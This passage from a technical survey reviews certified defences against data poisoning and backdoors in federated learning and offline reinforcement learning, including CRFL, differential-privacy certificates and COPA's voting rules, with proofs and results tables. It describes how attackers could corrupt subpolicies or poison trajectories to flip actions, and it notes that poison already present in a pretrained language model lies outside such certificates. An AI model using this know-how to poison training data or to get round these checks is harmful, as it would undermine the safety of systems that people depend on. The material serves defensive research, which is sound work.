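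The formulas also leave out prediction, which requires storing and running all N models. Cao and colleagues consider this practical, since the models can run in parallel and compression could shrink them. That is plausible for a server, but a phone that makes its own predictions would have to download 500 trained models. During training it downloaded and uploaded a model 100 times each, so this download would be two and a half times its entire training traffic. If the server makes the predictions instead, users have to send it their inputs, which is awkward for a method meant to keep data on the device.

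### Byzantine-robust aggregation bounds the parameters

Krum, Trimmed mean and Median are Byzantine-robust aggregation methods, named after the distributed computing term for participants that may behave arbitrarily. They limit changes to the model's parameters, but guaranteeing a prediction would also require knowing how much the output can change within those limits. For an input close to the border between two classes, a tiny parameter change may be enough to change the prediction. In 2021, Cao and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether these methods had any certified accuracy against even one malicious client.

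Newer work in this line still bounds the quality of the model as a whole. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, assume an honest server with its own trustworthy dataset. Their method requires only one honest client and no prior knowledge of how many clients are malicious. They prove a bound on the optimality gap, the difference between the trained model's loss and the lowest achievable loss.

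FLCert gives no guarantee once malicious clients control half the groups, so the 2025 guarantee is much stronger in that respect. But a model can have a low average loss and still misclassify the few inputs a backdoor attacker targets.

### CRFL certifies against small backdoors

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains one global model and certifies its individual predictions. After each round, the server clips the model's parameters, scaling them down if their overall size exceeds a limit ρ, and adds random Gaussian noise of level σ. After the last round, it clips without adding noise, makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote over their predictions. The certificate is a radius such that, if the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than this amount, the vote gives the same label as it would have without the attack.

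The proof has three steps.

1. In the attacked round, the poisoned updates move the global model by a limited amount. The amount grows with the size of the backdoor, the number of attackers, their share of poisoned data and the factor by which they scale up their updates. Because the server adds noise, the clean and the poisoned model become two overlapping probability distributions. The distance between them, which Xie and colleagues measure as KL divergence, is limited too.
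2. Each later round of honest training multiplies that limit by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This factor is below 1, so the two distributions draw closer.
3. The vote keeps its winner if the final divergence is at most −log(1 − (√pA − √pB)²), where pA is a lower bound on the winner's probability and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's. With pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.1, the limit is about 0.32.

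In theory, the second step makes the radius grow without limit as honest rounds accumulate. In the MNIST experiments, however, ρ was always more than 200 times σ, so the factor was effectively 1. More rounds raised certified accuracy but not the largest radius. To make the radius grow, Xie and colleagues recommend a smaller ratio of ρ to σ, which means adding more noise or clipping more tightly.

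The theorem holds only under narrow assumptions. All attackers must strike in the same round and train on backdoored data as the theorem describes. The loss must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, so the experiments used logistic regression, with 20 to 50 clients and usually one attacker. The radius also depends on the number of attackers and their scaling factor, which the server can't observe and has to assume.

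Cao and colleagues object to CRFL's guarantee because a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, so a single client can use an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover. In their comparison, they therefore set CRFL's certified accuracy to zero whenever at least one client is malicious.

CRFL came out before this objection but contains a partial answer. Xie and colleagues argue that they could extend the analysis to repeated attacks, by applying it to each attack period in turn, and perhaps to attackers who replace whole examples. Neither extension covers a client that skips training and sends arbitrary numbers. They also criticize ensemble federated learning for training hundreds of models and certifying only at the level of clients, whereas CRFL also certifies against changes to single examples and features. Choosing kN = n removes the extra training per client but still requires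 running hundreds of models.

In an independent test, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL stopped a strong backdoor attack only after the researchers raised the noise until the radius covered the whole trigger, and accuracy then fell badly. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also certifies a radius, so its guarantee has the same kind of limits, but it reports a larger radius and higher accuracy. With 20 clients, 3 of them malicious, its method had a radius of 4.54 and an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 0.15 and 71.6% for CRFL.

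### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of hiding any one person's contribution to a computation. A training procedure M has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of users that differ in one user and any set E of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

where D and D′ are the data of the two sets. To achieve this in federated learning, the server clips each client's update and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

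Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a poisoning certificate. If one user can hardly affect the distribution of trained models, one malicious user can hardly affect the average prediction. Let F_A and F_B be the average confidence, over all the randomness in training, in the leading class and in the runner-up. One malicious user can lower F_A to no less than e^(−ε)(F_A − δ) and raise F_B to no more than e^ε·F_B + δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if

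F_A > e^(2ε)·F_B + (1 + e^ε)·δ

For several malicious users, the privacy guarantee weakens with each one, and the prediction holds for any number below

K = (1/2ε) · log[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

Unlike CRFL, this certificate covers clients that send arbitrary updates, because the server clips every update it receives. It also needs no fixed random seeds, because it applies to an average over random training runs. Similar reasoning gives certificates for policies in offline reinforcement learning.

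The certificates cover only a few malicious users. On a two-class version of MNIST (zeros against ones) with 200 users, the best setting, ε = 0.63, gave 97% accuracy on clean data and a guarantee against about 4 malicious users. By the formula, K would be only about 4.5 at this ε even if the model were completely certain of every answer. A smaller ε raises this ceiling, but the extra noise makes the model less confident, and beyond some point the certificate shrinks. FLCert's 81% on all ten MNIST digits, against 10% malicious clients, looks far better, though the two set-ups differ in many ways.

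Computing the average over all training runs is impossible, so Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate it. That is twice as many as FLCert's 500, and each model learns from the whole pool of users. Each extra model also weakens the privacy guarantee, so 1,000 models with a privacy budget of ε each have a combined budget of 1,000ε. Training a single model would protect privacy well but give little confidence in the certificate.

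Xie and colleagues proved a second guarantee that degrades more gradually. It is a lower bound on the attacker's loss, such as the loss on images with a backdoor trigger, where a low loss means a successful attack. Stronger privacy always raised this bound, whereas the guarantee of unchanged predictions was strongest at an intermediate value of ε.

### Unlike clients and language models

Differences between clients' data also weaken the privacy-based certificate. When Xie and colleagues made the data less alike, the global model became less accurate, the gap between F_A and F_B narrowed, and they could certify against fewer malicious clients. They suggest using training algorithms designed for clients with dissimilar data.

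CARVY-FL still relies on client groups and a vote to handle clients that differ from one another. Kritharakis and colleagues also sort clients, by their loss, but their guarantee doesn't come from a vote.

The language experiments in this work are small. FLCert's Reddit model and Xie and colleagues' tweet classifier are both two-layer LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. These experiments avoid a problem that would arise in fine-tuning a large language model in client groups, where every group would start from the same pretrained model and the certificate would not cover poison already in it.

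## Offline reinforcement learning: certifying single actions (2022)

Reinforcement learning trains systems that act, such as a program that drives a car or plays a game. Unlike a classifier's answers, each action affects the next input the system receives. If a driving program steers left, the car is in a different lane a second later, with different traffic around it. Wu and colleagues brought partition-and-vote certificates to reinforcement learning with COPA.

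### Learning to act from a log

At each time step the system, usually called the agent, is in some state, such as the current screen of a video game. It picks an action from a fixed list, such as left, right or stay. It then receives a reward, a number measuring how well the step went, and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The rule that chooses an action for each state is the policy. A good policy collects a high total reward over the episode, which may mean accepting a low reward now for a better position later.

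A trajectory is the record of one episode. For each step, it lists the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and learns from the results, which can be expensive or dangerous with patients, cars or robots. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from a log of trajectories that another policy, human or machine, produced earlier. However, the learner can't check a record by trying the action itself. If an attacker adds episodes to a driving log in which the car accelerates towards pedestrians and earns high rewards, the learner's only evidence against them is the log's genuine trajectories.

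### One part for each trajectory

COPA divides the log into u parts by hashing each trajectory as a whole. For video games, Wu and colleagues use the sum of the pixel values in all of a trajectory's frames as its hash. In their driving simulator the states are decimal numbers, so they first turn each number into an integer by splitting its 32 bits into two halves and adding them. They then train one base model, which the paper calls a subpolicy, on each part, always with the same offline algorithm. All u subpolicies vote on each action.

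The certificate counts trajectories rather than single steps. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a good reason for this when the attacker interferes during data collection. One altered action changes the next state, and through it the rest of the episode, so the number of steps the attacker altered directly is a poor measure of how much the data changed.

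An attacker who edits the finished log can change single steps without affecting the others. COPA also covers this attack, but it counts editing one step in each of 20 trajectories as replacing all 20, even if each has thousands of untouched steps.

COPA measures the size of an attack by the number of trajectories that appear in only one of the two logs, clean or poisoned. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as 1. Replacing one counts as 2, as altering an example does in Levine and Feizi, because the new trajectory may fall into a different part. A certified level of 7 therefore covers seven added trajectories but only three replaced ones.

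### What a certified action guarantees

Wu and colleagues call their first guarantee per-state action stability. An action in a given state is certified at level K if the voted policy would still choose it there after training on any log within distance K of the clean one. They illustrate why this matters with a car that must brake when it sees a pedestrian.

In classification, each prediction can be certified separately because the test inputs don't depend on the classifier's answers. In reinforcement learning, one changed action can make the certificates for later steps irrelevant. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the certified level is at least 5 at every step except step 40, where it is 1. Two poisoned trajectories may be enough to change the action at step 40. After that, the agent may be in states that the clean run never visited, and the levels computed for steps 41 to 100 don't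 apply to those states.

If every step has a level of at least K, no attack of size K can change the run, assuming the same chance events. The first action stays the same, so the agent reaches the same second state, where the action is again the same, and so on to the end. The level of the whole run is therefore the level of its weakest step, and a run of a thousand steps has many chances to include a weak one.

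Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make a related criticism of certificates against attacks on a trained agent. They write that earlier work certified the agent's behaviour separately at each time step, and only against attackers who do not adapt. Only the first limitation applies to poisoning, because a poisoner finishes work before the run begins. Wu and colleagues therefore also certify a lower bound on the total reward, by tracing the runs that an attack could cause.

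### PARL: voting at the current state

PARL (Per-State Partition Aggregation), the simplest of COPA's three voting rules, is Deep Partition Aggregation with actions in place of classes. Each subpolicy votes for an action based only on the current state, and the certified level is again half the vote margin, rounded down after allowing for ties.

Suppose 50 subpolicies cast 26 votes for "forward", 20 for "stop" and 4 for "back", and ties go to "forward". The margin is 6, so the certified level is 3, and a fourth poisoned trajectory can change the action.

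Wu and colleagues prove that this level is tight by describing a learning algorithm that reaches the worst case. The algorithm finds the nearest state in its log and repeats whichever action earned the most there. The attacker inserts one trajectory into each of four parts whose policies voted "forward", showing the current state, the action "stop" and an enormous reward. The attacker can adjust details such as the size of the reward until each trajectory falls into the intended part. As in FLCert's tightness proof, the algorithm is much easier to fool than any sensible learner.

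PARL is weakest at what Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, where the subpolicies disagree. They suggest that these states may lie close to the boundary between two actions, either because of poisoning or because the decision is hard. An attacker can do harm by changing the policy in only a few states. In Pong, a wrong move just as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round, however well the agent played until then.

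### TPARL: voting over the last few states

TPARL (Temporal Partition Aggregation) adds up all the subpolicies' votes over the last W states and takes the action with the highest total. The idea is that good actions often stay the same for several steps, so when the subpolicies disagree on a state, their clearer votes on the states just before it can decide the action.

The attacker can also do more damage, because a poisoned subpolicy can change its vote on every state in the window. To find the certified level, let a be the winning action and a′ a rival. If the attacker takes over subpolicy i, the worst it can do is vote for a′ all W times. Action a loses every vote that subpolicy i had given it. Action a′ gains W votes, minus those it already had from that subpolicy. The margin between them therefore shrinks by at most

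h(i) = (i's votes for a) + W − (i's votes for a′)

This number is 2W for a subpolicy that always voted for a, W for one that split its votes evenly, and 0 for one that already voted for a′ every time. An attacker with K poisoned trajectories can take over at most K subpolicies, and would do best to choose those with the largest h. So the calculation is:

1. Compute h(i) for every subpolicy and sort the values from largest to smallest.
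2. Add them up from the top for as long as the sum does not exceed votes(a) − votes(a′) − t, where t is 1 if a tie would go to a′ and 0 otherwise.
3. The number of values added is the level against a′.
4. Repeat for every rival action and take the smallest result.

Suppose the window has four states, and the 50 subpolicies cast 120 votes for "forward", 60 for "stop" and 20 for other actions. The margin is 60. If the most influential subpolicies voted "forward" all four times, each can shift the margin by 8 by switching its votes to "stop". Seven of them can shift it by 56, which is too little to overturn it, but eight can shift it by 64. The certified level is therefore 7. If the votes at the current state are 26 to 20, they would certify only 3 on their own.

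The certified level can be higher for the same vote totals if the votes are spread differently. If even the strongest supporters of "forward" had voted "stop" once, no subpolicy could shift the margin by more than 6, and the level would be 10. A cruder method would assume that every subpolicy can shift the margin by the full 2W, and would report 7 in both cases. The difference matters more in an example from Wu and colleagues, in which three subpolicies each vote four times for one action and then once for the other. The margin is 12 − 3 = 9 and each subpolicy can shift it by 8, so the level is 1, whereas the cruder method divides 9 by 10 and certifies nothing.

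The certified level never exceeds u/2, however long the window, because an attacker who takes over a little more than half of the subpolicies succeeds even if all of them originally agreed on every state. The window replaces the margin at the current state with roughly the average margin over several states. This raises the level when the vote at the current state is unusually close and lowers it when the vote is unusually lopsided.

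TPARL's level is tight in the same sense as PARL's. The proof uses the same learner as PARL's, except that each inserted trajectory covers every state in the window. The certificate also takes those states as given. If the attack has already changed an earlier action, the agent may reach a different window of states, which the computed level doesn't cover.

### DPARL: letting the votes choose the window

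A fixed window's length is chosen in advance and has to suit every state. DPARL (Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation) instead chooses the length at each step. For each length up to a maximum, it divides the top action's vote lead over the runner-up by the number of states in the window, then uses the window with the largest average lead.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how the attacker can exploit this choice. There are six subpolicies and two actions, and the agent is at its eighth step. Three subpolicies have voted for action 1 throughout. Two others voted for action 1 until the current state, where they switched to action 2. The last has voted four times for each action, most recently for action 2. The vote at the current state is therefore 3 to 3, and action 1 wins only on the tie-break, so PARL certifies nothing.

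DPARL looks at all eight states, where the lead is largest. Now let the attacker take over two of the three steady subpolicies and make them vote for action 2 every time:

| Window | Votes before the attack | Average lead | Votes after the attack | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 3 to 3 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 4 for action 2 |
| All eight states | 42 to 6 | 4.5 for action 1 | 26 to 22 | 0.5 for action 1 |

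Over all eight states, action 1 still wins after the attack, so a fixed window of eight would have a certified level of 2. But the average lead is now largest at the current state alone, so DPARL switches to that window and picks action 2. Its certified level is only 1, because an attacker can change its action by giving a different window the largest average lead, without overturning the long window's vote.

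The certificate for DPARL therefore has to guard against two kinds of attack. One leaves the window W unchanged and overturns its vote, which the TPARL calculation already covers. The other moves the choice to a different window V, where a rival a′ wins. For that, the attacker needs

[votes in V for a′ − votes in V for b] / V ≥ [votes in W for a − votes in W for c] / W

where b is the runner-up to a′ in V and c is the runner-up to a in W. (If ties go to a, the left side must be strictly larger.) As with TPARL, the calculation finds the most that each subpolicy could contribute to the attack, sorts these amounts and counts how many subpolicies the attacker needs. It does this for every other window and every pair of actions, and the smallest count limits the certified level.

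This level is safe but may be lower than necessary. The true runner-up in V depends on the votes after the attack, which the defender can't know, so the calculation uses the strongest competitor of a′ in V before the attack. If the attack makes another action the runner-up, a′ has a smaller lead than calculated, and the attacker needs more poisoned trajectories than the certificate assumes. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can compute a tight level for DPARL.

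### Certified levels on two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested the three rules on two Atari games and a driving simulator. In Freeway, the agent crosses a busy road, and in Breakout, it moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In the simulator, Highway, it drives among other cars.

They trained the subpolicies with three algorithms, DQN, QR-DQN and C51. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the average total future reward from each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. QR-DQN and C51 estimate a probability distribution over that total instead of only its average.

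For each combination they ran 20 episodes and computed the certified level at every step. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps for the Atari games and 30 steps for Highway. The table gives the certified level averaged over the steps of an episode, with 50 parts, a window of 4 for TPARL and a maximum window of 5 for DPARL. The highest possible level is 25.

| Environment | Algorithm | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
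|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Freeway | C51 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Highway | C51 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The environment affects the certified level far more than the voting rule or the algorithm does. Under PARL, an average level of 17 on Freeway means the winning action typically leads by about 34 votes out of 50. On Breakout it leads by four or five votes, and two or three poisoned trajectories could change a typical action.

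Window voting raises the average on Freeway by less than one trajectory, though the paper's abstract calls the improvement from rules like TPARL significant. The average may understate the benefit, since the windows are meant to help the few contested states. On Highway, both window rules lower the average for all three algorithms. On Breakout, they never raise it with 50 parts, but with 30 parts TPARL does slightly better than PARL for DQN and C51.

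Wu and colleagues also conclude that QR-DQN and C51 consistently do better than DQN, but their averages don't support this. On Highway, QR-DQN's average is below DQN's under every rule. On Freeway, the results are too close to separate the algorithms, and with 30 parts DQN has the highest average under all three rules.

Using more parts helped everywhere. On Freeway, PARL's average level with DQN rose from 9.9 with 30 parts to 16.8 with 50, about two thirds of the maximum in both cases. The subpolicies agreed about as well with less data each, so an even finer split would probably raise the level further. The Freeway log has 121,892 trajectories, so each of the 50 parts has about 2,400. The highest possible level with 50 parts is 25 trajectories, which is only 0.02% of the Freeway log and 0.01% of the 209,049 trajectories for Breakout.

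Finer splits require more computation, however. In Deep Partition Aggregation, each base model trains quickly because its part is small, but in COPA's Atari experiments, every subpolicy trained for 50 rounds of a million sampled steps each, as much as a single policy trained on the whole log. Fifty subpolicies therefore took 50 times as much training. Running 50 DQN subpolicies was also slow. An episode under DPARL took 79 seconds on Freeway and 108 on Breakout, compared with 2.5 and 2.0 seconds for a single policy.

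### The cost in reward

To see what the voting costs, Wu and colleagues compared the total reward on clean data with that of one policy trained on the whole log. These are the averages over 20 episodes for DQN, with 50 parts:

| Environment | Ordinary training | PARL | TPARL, W = 2 | TPARL, W = 3 | TPARL, W = 4 | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
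| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 37.9 | 25.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

On Freeway, certification reduces the reward only slightly under any rule. On Highway, PARL causes no measurable loss of reward, which is surprising because each subpolicy was trained on only a fiftieth of the log. But even a window of two states cuts the Highway reward by more than 40%.

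The Breakout results are harder to interpret. The ordinary policy's reward averaged 98 with a standard deviation of 117 between episodes, so 20 episodes are too few to establish whether PARL's 60 is really worse. Wu and colleagues correctly stress that their policies vary less, but TPARL with a window of four scores consistently very low. Its average certified level of 1.9 applies to the actions of a policy that plays badly even without an attack.

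### Why windows suit Freeway

Window voting combines the votes from the last few states, so it assumes that the same action is right in all of them. This usually holds on Freeway, where the agent goes forward in most steps and stops only to let traffic pass.

In Breakout, the agent has to keep reversing the paddle to meet the ball at the right angle. Votes from three steps ago may favour moving left when the ball now requires moving right, so counting them delays the turn. On Highway, the traffic around the car changes quickly. The DQN agent with 50 parts changed its action in 56% of steps under PARL, 40% under DPARL and 26% under TPARL with a window of four. Rewards were also highest under PARL and lowest under TPARL.

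Lower certified levels have the same cause. When the neighbouring states favour different actions, the votes in a window cancel out and the margin shrinks.

This limits the idea's usefulness. It was meant for bottleneck states, and Wu and colleagues write that Freeway has very few of them, because the agent meets similar traffic everywhere on the road. Breakout has obvious ones, such as when the ball comes down to the paddle, but that is also when the agent most needs to ignore what it was doing before. DPARL can shorten its window in such cases, and it used an average of between two and three of a possible five states. That recovered part of the lost reward on Breakout and Highway but didn't raise the certified levels above PARL's.

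### Noisy training as an alternative

Liu and colleagues certify single actions without splitting the log. They use differential privacy as in the federated certificates, with trajectories in place of users. They train 50 policies with clipping and added noise, take the action that most of them choose, and compute how many trajectories an attacker would have to poison for another action to get as many votes.

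They compared this with PARL, which they ran themselves with 50 parts. For DQN, the results were:

| Environment | Method | Average reward | Average certified level (trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | none |
| Freeway | PARL, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
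| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | none |
| Breakout | PARL, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar reward, noisy training certifies almost six times as many trajectories on Freeway but only one more on Breakout. With 50 parts, voting can't close the Freeway gap because its level can never exceed 25. Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change, while COPA counts it as two, so these numbers understate the advantage of noisy training against an attacker who alters existing trajectories. However, their certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, while PARL's is certain.

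In this comparison, PARL's certified levels are well below the 16.8 that Wu and colleagues found on Freeway and far above their 2.1 on Breakout. Liu and colleagues used different logs, with only 976 trajectories for Freeway, about 20 per part, and 3,648 for Breakout. A certified level evidently depends on the log and the training at least as much as on the voting rule, so the two papers' levels can't be compared directly.

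Liu and colleagues also object that COPA works only for discrete actions and deterministic environments. Voting does need a short list of actions, because 50 subpolicies choosing a steering angle would rarely pick exactly the same one. But Liu and colleagues' own certificate for single actions has the same restriction, and only their bound on the total reward extends to continuous actions. COPA assumes a deterministic environment only for its reward bound, since its certificates for single actions hold in whatever state the agent reaches.

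## Offline reinforcement learning: certifying the total reward (2022–2026)

An operator who deploys an agent mostly cares how well whole episodes go, and certified levels for single actions don't measure that. For example, suppose a car's episode lasts two steps, and at each step it can steer straight, left or right. Ties go to whichever action comes first in that list. At the start, 50 subpolicies cast 20 votes for straight, 18 for left and 12 for right. The car goes straight and reaches an easy stretch of road, where straight gets 40 votes, left 6 and right 4. It goes straight again and finishes with a total reward of 10.

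Under PARL, which takes a plain vote at the current state, the certified level is 1 at the first step and 17 at the second. The average of 9 is misleadingly high because two poisoned trajectories can send the car left at the start, into a lane that the clean run never visited, where neither level applies.

Wu and colleagues therefore define a second certificate. For a poisoning size K, it is a lower bound on the total reward collected by a policy trained on any log within distance K of the clean one. To compute this bound, the defender must know which actions an attack of size K can force in each state, and where those actions lead.

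### Which actions an attack can force

The possible action set of a state contains every action that the voted policy might choose there after an attack of size K. Wu and colleagues compute this set exactly for PARL.

Suppose the attacker wants action a to win. Each poisoned trajectory corrupts at most one subpolicy, so a can gain at most K votes. Every rival b must then end up below a, or level with it if a wins their ties. If b has too many votes for that, the attacker has to take the excess away. The attacker can do this only by corrupting subpolicies that voted for b, and each of them cast just one vote in this state. So a is possible exactly when the votes that all the rivals must lose add up to no more than K:

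Σ max(votes(b) − votes(a) − K + t, 0) ≤ K

The sum runs over the rivals b, and t is 1 if b wins a tie against a and 0 otherwise. Here is the calculation for the car's first step:

| Action the attacker wants | K | Most votes it can reach | Votes that straight must lose | Votes that the other rival must lose | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 19 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Left | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
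| Right | 5 | 17 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Right | 6 | 18 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Left becomes possible at 2 corrupted subpolicies and right at 6. A simpler method that compares each action only with the current winner would count right as possible at 5, because straight has to lose only 4 votes. But left must also lose 2, so 5 is too few. The gap is larger in an example from Wu and colleagues with votes of 10, 9 and 1, where the simpler method counts the last action as possible at 5 and the exact condition only at 7.

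For every action in the exact set, Wu and colleagues also construct an attack that makes the policy choose it. They use the same gullible learner as in their other tightness proofs.

### COPA-SEARCH

A tree search called COPA-SEARCH computes the reward bound. It adapts a search from *CROP* (2022), a paper on attackers who tamper with what a trained agent observes.

1. Run the voted policy without any poisoning and note its total reward. This is the bound for K = 0.
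2. At every state along the way, work out the smallest poisoning size that would make another action possible, and put that action in a queue ordered by size.
3. Take the smallest size in the queue. Go back to the state it belongs to, take the new action, and continue to the end of the episode. In each new state, follow every action that is possible at this size, and queue the ones that need a larger size.
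4. When no runs are left to explore at this size, the lowest total reward found so far is the new bound. It holds until the next size in the queue.
5. Repeat up to a chosen limit.

Suppose that turning left at the start takes the car to a state where 26 subpolicies vote to go straight and 24 vote to turn left. Going straight then gives a total reward of 8, while turning left again takes the car off the road and gives a total of 1. Turning right at the start leads to a state where 45 subpolicies vote to go straight, which gives a total of 5.

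| Poisoning size | Runs that become possible | Their rewards | Certified total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight, straight | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Left, straight and left, left | 8 and 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Right, straight | 5 | 1 |

The bound is still 10 for one poisoned trajectory but falls to 1 for two. No other action becomes possible below a size of 18.

The defender can stop the search at any point and keep the bounds for the sizes already finished. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a run as soon as its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, because that run can't lower the bound.

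### A safe bound that can be too low

Wu and colleagues list PARL's reward certificate as tight, but their proof considers one state at a time. It shows that for each possible action in a given state, some attack can force that action, which doesn't mean that one attack can force a whole sequence of actions.

In the car example, suppose the 20 subpolicies that voted for straight at the start all vote for left in the second state, where left has 24 votes in total. To force a left turn at the start, the attacker must corrupt at least one of those 20. To force another left turn in the second state with only two corruptions, both corrupted subpolicies must be ones that voted for straight there, and none of the 20 did. No pair of subpolicies can force both turns, so the worst reward that two poisoned trajectories can cause is 8. The search returns 1 because it lets the attacker corrupt different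 subpolicies in each state.

Certified accuracy for classifiers is pessimistic for the same reason. Both bounds are still safe because they can only underestimate performance. A search that tracked which subpolicies the attacker had already corrupted would give a tighter bound, but it would have to check many more cases.

### What the search requires

The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If an attack could force either of two actions at 20 steps of every run, there would be about a million runs to follow, and at 40 steps there would be about a trillion. The tree also grows with the poisoning size. With 50 parts, an attacker who corrupts 26 subpolicies can force any action in any state, so the bound is the worst reward that any sequence of actions could produce.

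Wu and colleagues therefore certified the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. Only Highway's episodes, at 30 steps, were short enough to certify in full. They argue that shorter runs are enough to compare algorithms, which is reasonable, but an operator still has no guarantee for a full game of Freeway or Breakout.

The search assumes a fixed starting state and an environment where the same action in the same state always has the same result. For environments with chance events, Wu and colleagues suggest repeating each action many times and following all the likely outcomes. The certificate would then hold only with high probability, and the search tree would branch on chance events as well as on the attacker's choices.

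The search also has a less discussed requirement. The defender has to take a forced action to find out where it leads, usually in a simulator that can restart from any state. A hospital that can't experiment on patients therefore can't run this search without a simulator accurate enough to trust. Certificates for single actions don't have this problem, because they need only the votes in the states that the agent reaches.

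### Why window voting makes exact sets hard to compute

For TPARL, which adds up votes over the last few states, a simple calculation gives a set of possible actions that may be too large. For each rival of an action, it checks whether corrupting the K subpolicies with the most influence on that pair could put the action ahead. The action counts as possible if it passes this check for every rival. The set may be too large because the K subpolicies can differ from one rival to the next, while the attacker can corrupt only one set of K.

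Wu and colleagues prove that finding the exact set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve set cover, a classic hard problem. In set cover, the task is to decide whether K sets from a given collection can together contain every element, for example, whether fire stations at K sites from a list can reach every district of a city.

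In the proof, each element becomes a rival action, and each set becomes a subpolicy that votes, over the window, for the elements in that set. Extra subpolicies top up the counts until every rival has exactly K × W votes, where W is the window length. The attacker wants to force an action that nobody voted for, and can give it K × W votes by corrupting K subpolicies. That ties with every rival, and the rivals win ties, so each rival has to lose at least one vote. This happens only if the corrupted subpolicies had together voted for every rival, so the attacker has to solve set cover.

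PARL avoids this because each subpolicy casts only one vote in each state. Corrupting a subpolicy weakens at most one rival, so simple counting is enough. Under TPARL, a subpolicy can split its votes among several rivals, so it matters which subpolicies the attacker combines.

| Voting rule | Certified level of a single action | Possible action set |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | Tight | Exact, by counting |
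| TPARL | Tight | Safe but may be too large; the exact set is NP-complete |
| DPARL | Safe; nobody has shown a tight level | Safe but may be too large; open whether a fast exact method exists |

DPARL chooses its window from the votes, and its set contains the action chosen on clean data, the actions that could win in the same window, and those that could win if the choice moved to another window.

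It is easy to find the smallest attack that changes the policy's action, but deciding whether K corruptions can force one particular action is NP-complete. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of TPARL's robustness.

That reading overstates the result. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as problems grow, and the proof needs a very large number of actions and a very long window. Freeway has three actions and Breakout four, and the window in the experiments had four states. An attacker needs to decide only how many subpolicies to corrupt from each voting pattern. There are 15 patterns for four votes over three actions and 35 over four, so the optimisation problem is small. The attacker also doesn't need the smallest attack, just one within the attack budget. Meanwhile, for the defender, a possible action set that is too large adds runs to the tree and may lower the certified reward.

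### Reward bounds on the three environments

Wu and colleagues computed reward bounds for all three voting rules and all three learning algorithms, with 30 and 50 parts. They plot the bounds as curves and give exact numbers only for clean data. With PARL and 50 DQN subpolicies, these are:

| Environment | Steps in the certified run | Reward without poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 400 | 4 |
| Breakout | 75 | 2 |
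| Highway | 30 | 28.31 |

The bounds start from these values and fall as the poisoning size rises, but on the two Atari games the starting values are already low. In Freeway, each crossing of the road earns one point, so the bound can take only five values, from 4 down to 0. The Breakout run covers just the opening of a game. The same policy averaged 60 points over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a certificate for its first two points gives little information about how it would play after an attack.

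Policies tolerated more poisoning on Freeway than on Breakout or Highway, and 50 parts gave better bounds than 30, as they did for single actions. The two window rules beat PARL on Freeway but not on Breakout or Highway. DPARL sometimes did worse than TPARL, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because attackers can manipulate its choice of window or because its possible action set is looser. QR-DQN and C51 almost always had higher bounds than DQN, a clearer advantage than in the single-action averages. The ranking of the methods changed little with run length.

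The most specific figures come from Liu and colleagues, who compare COPA with their own method. They report that COPA can guarantee a loss of less than half the reward when 0.008% of Freeway's trajectories are poisoned, or about ten of 121,892. For Breakout they give 0.0075%, or about 16 of 209,049. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that Freeway tolerates more poisoning than Breakout, so the Breakout figure may be unreliable.

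### Reward bounds from noisy training

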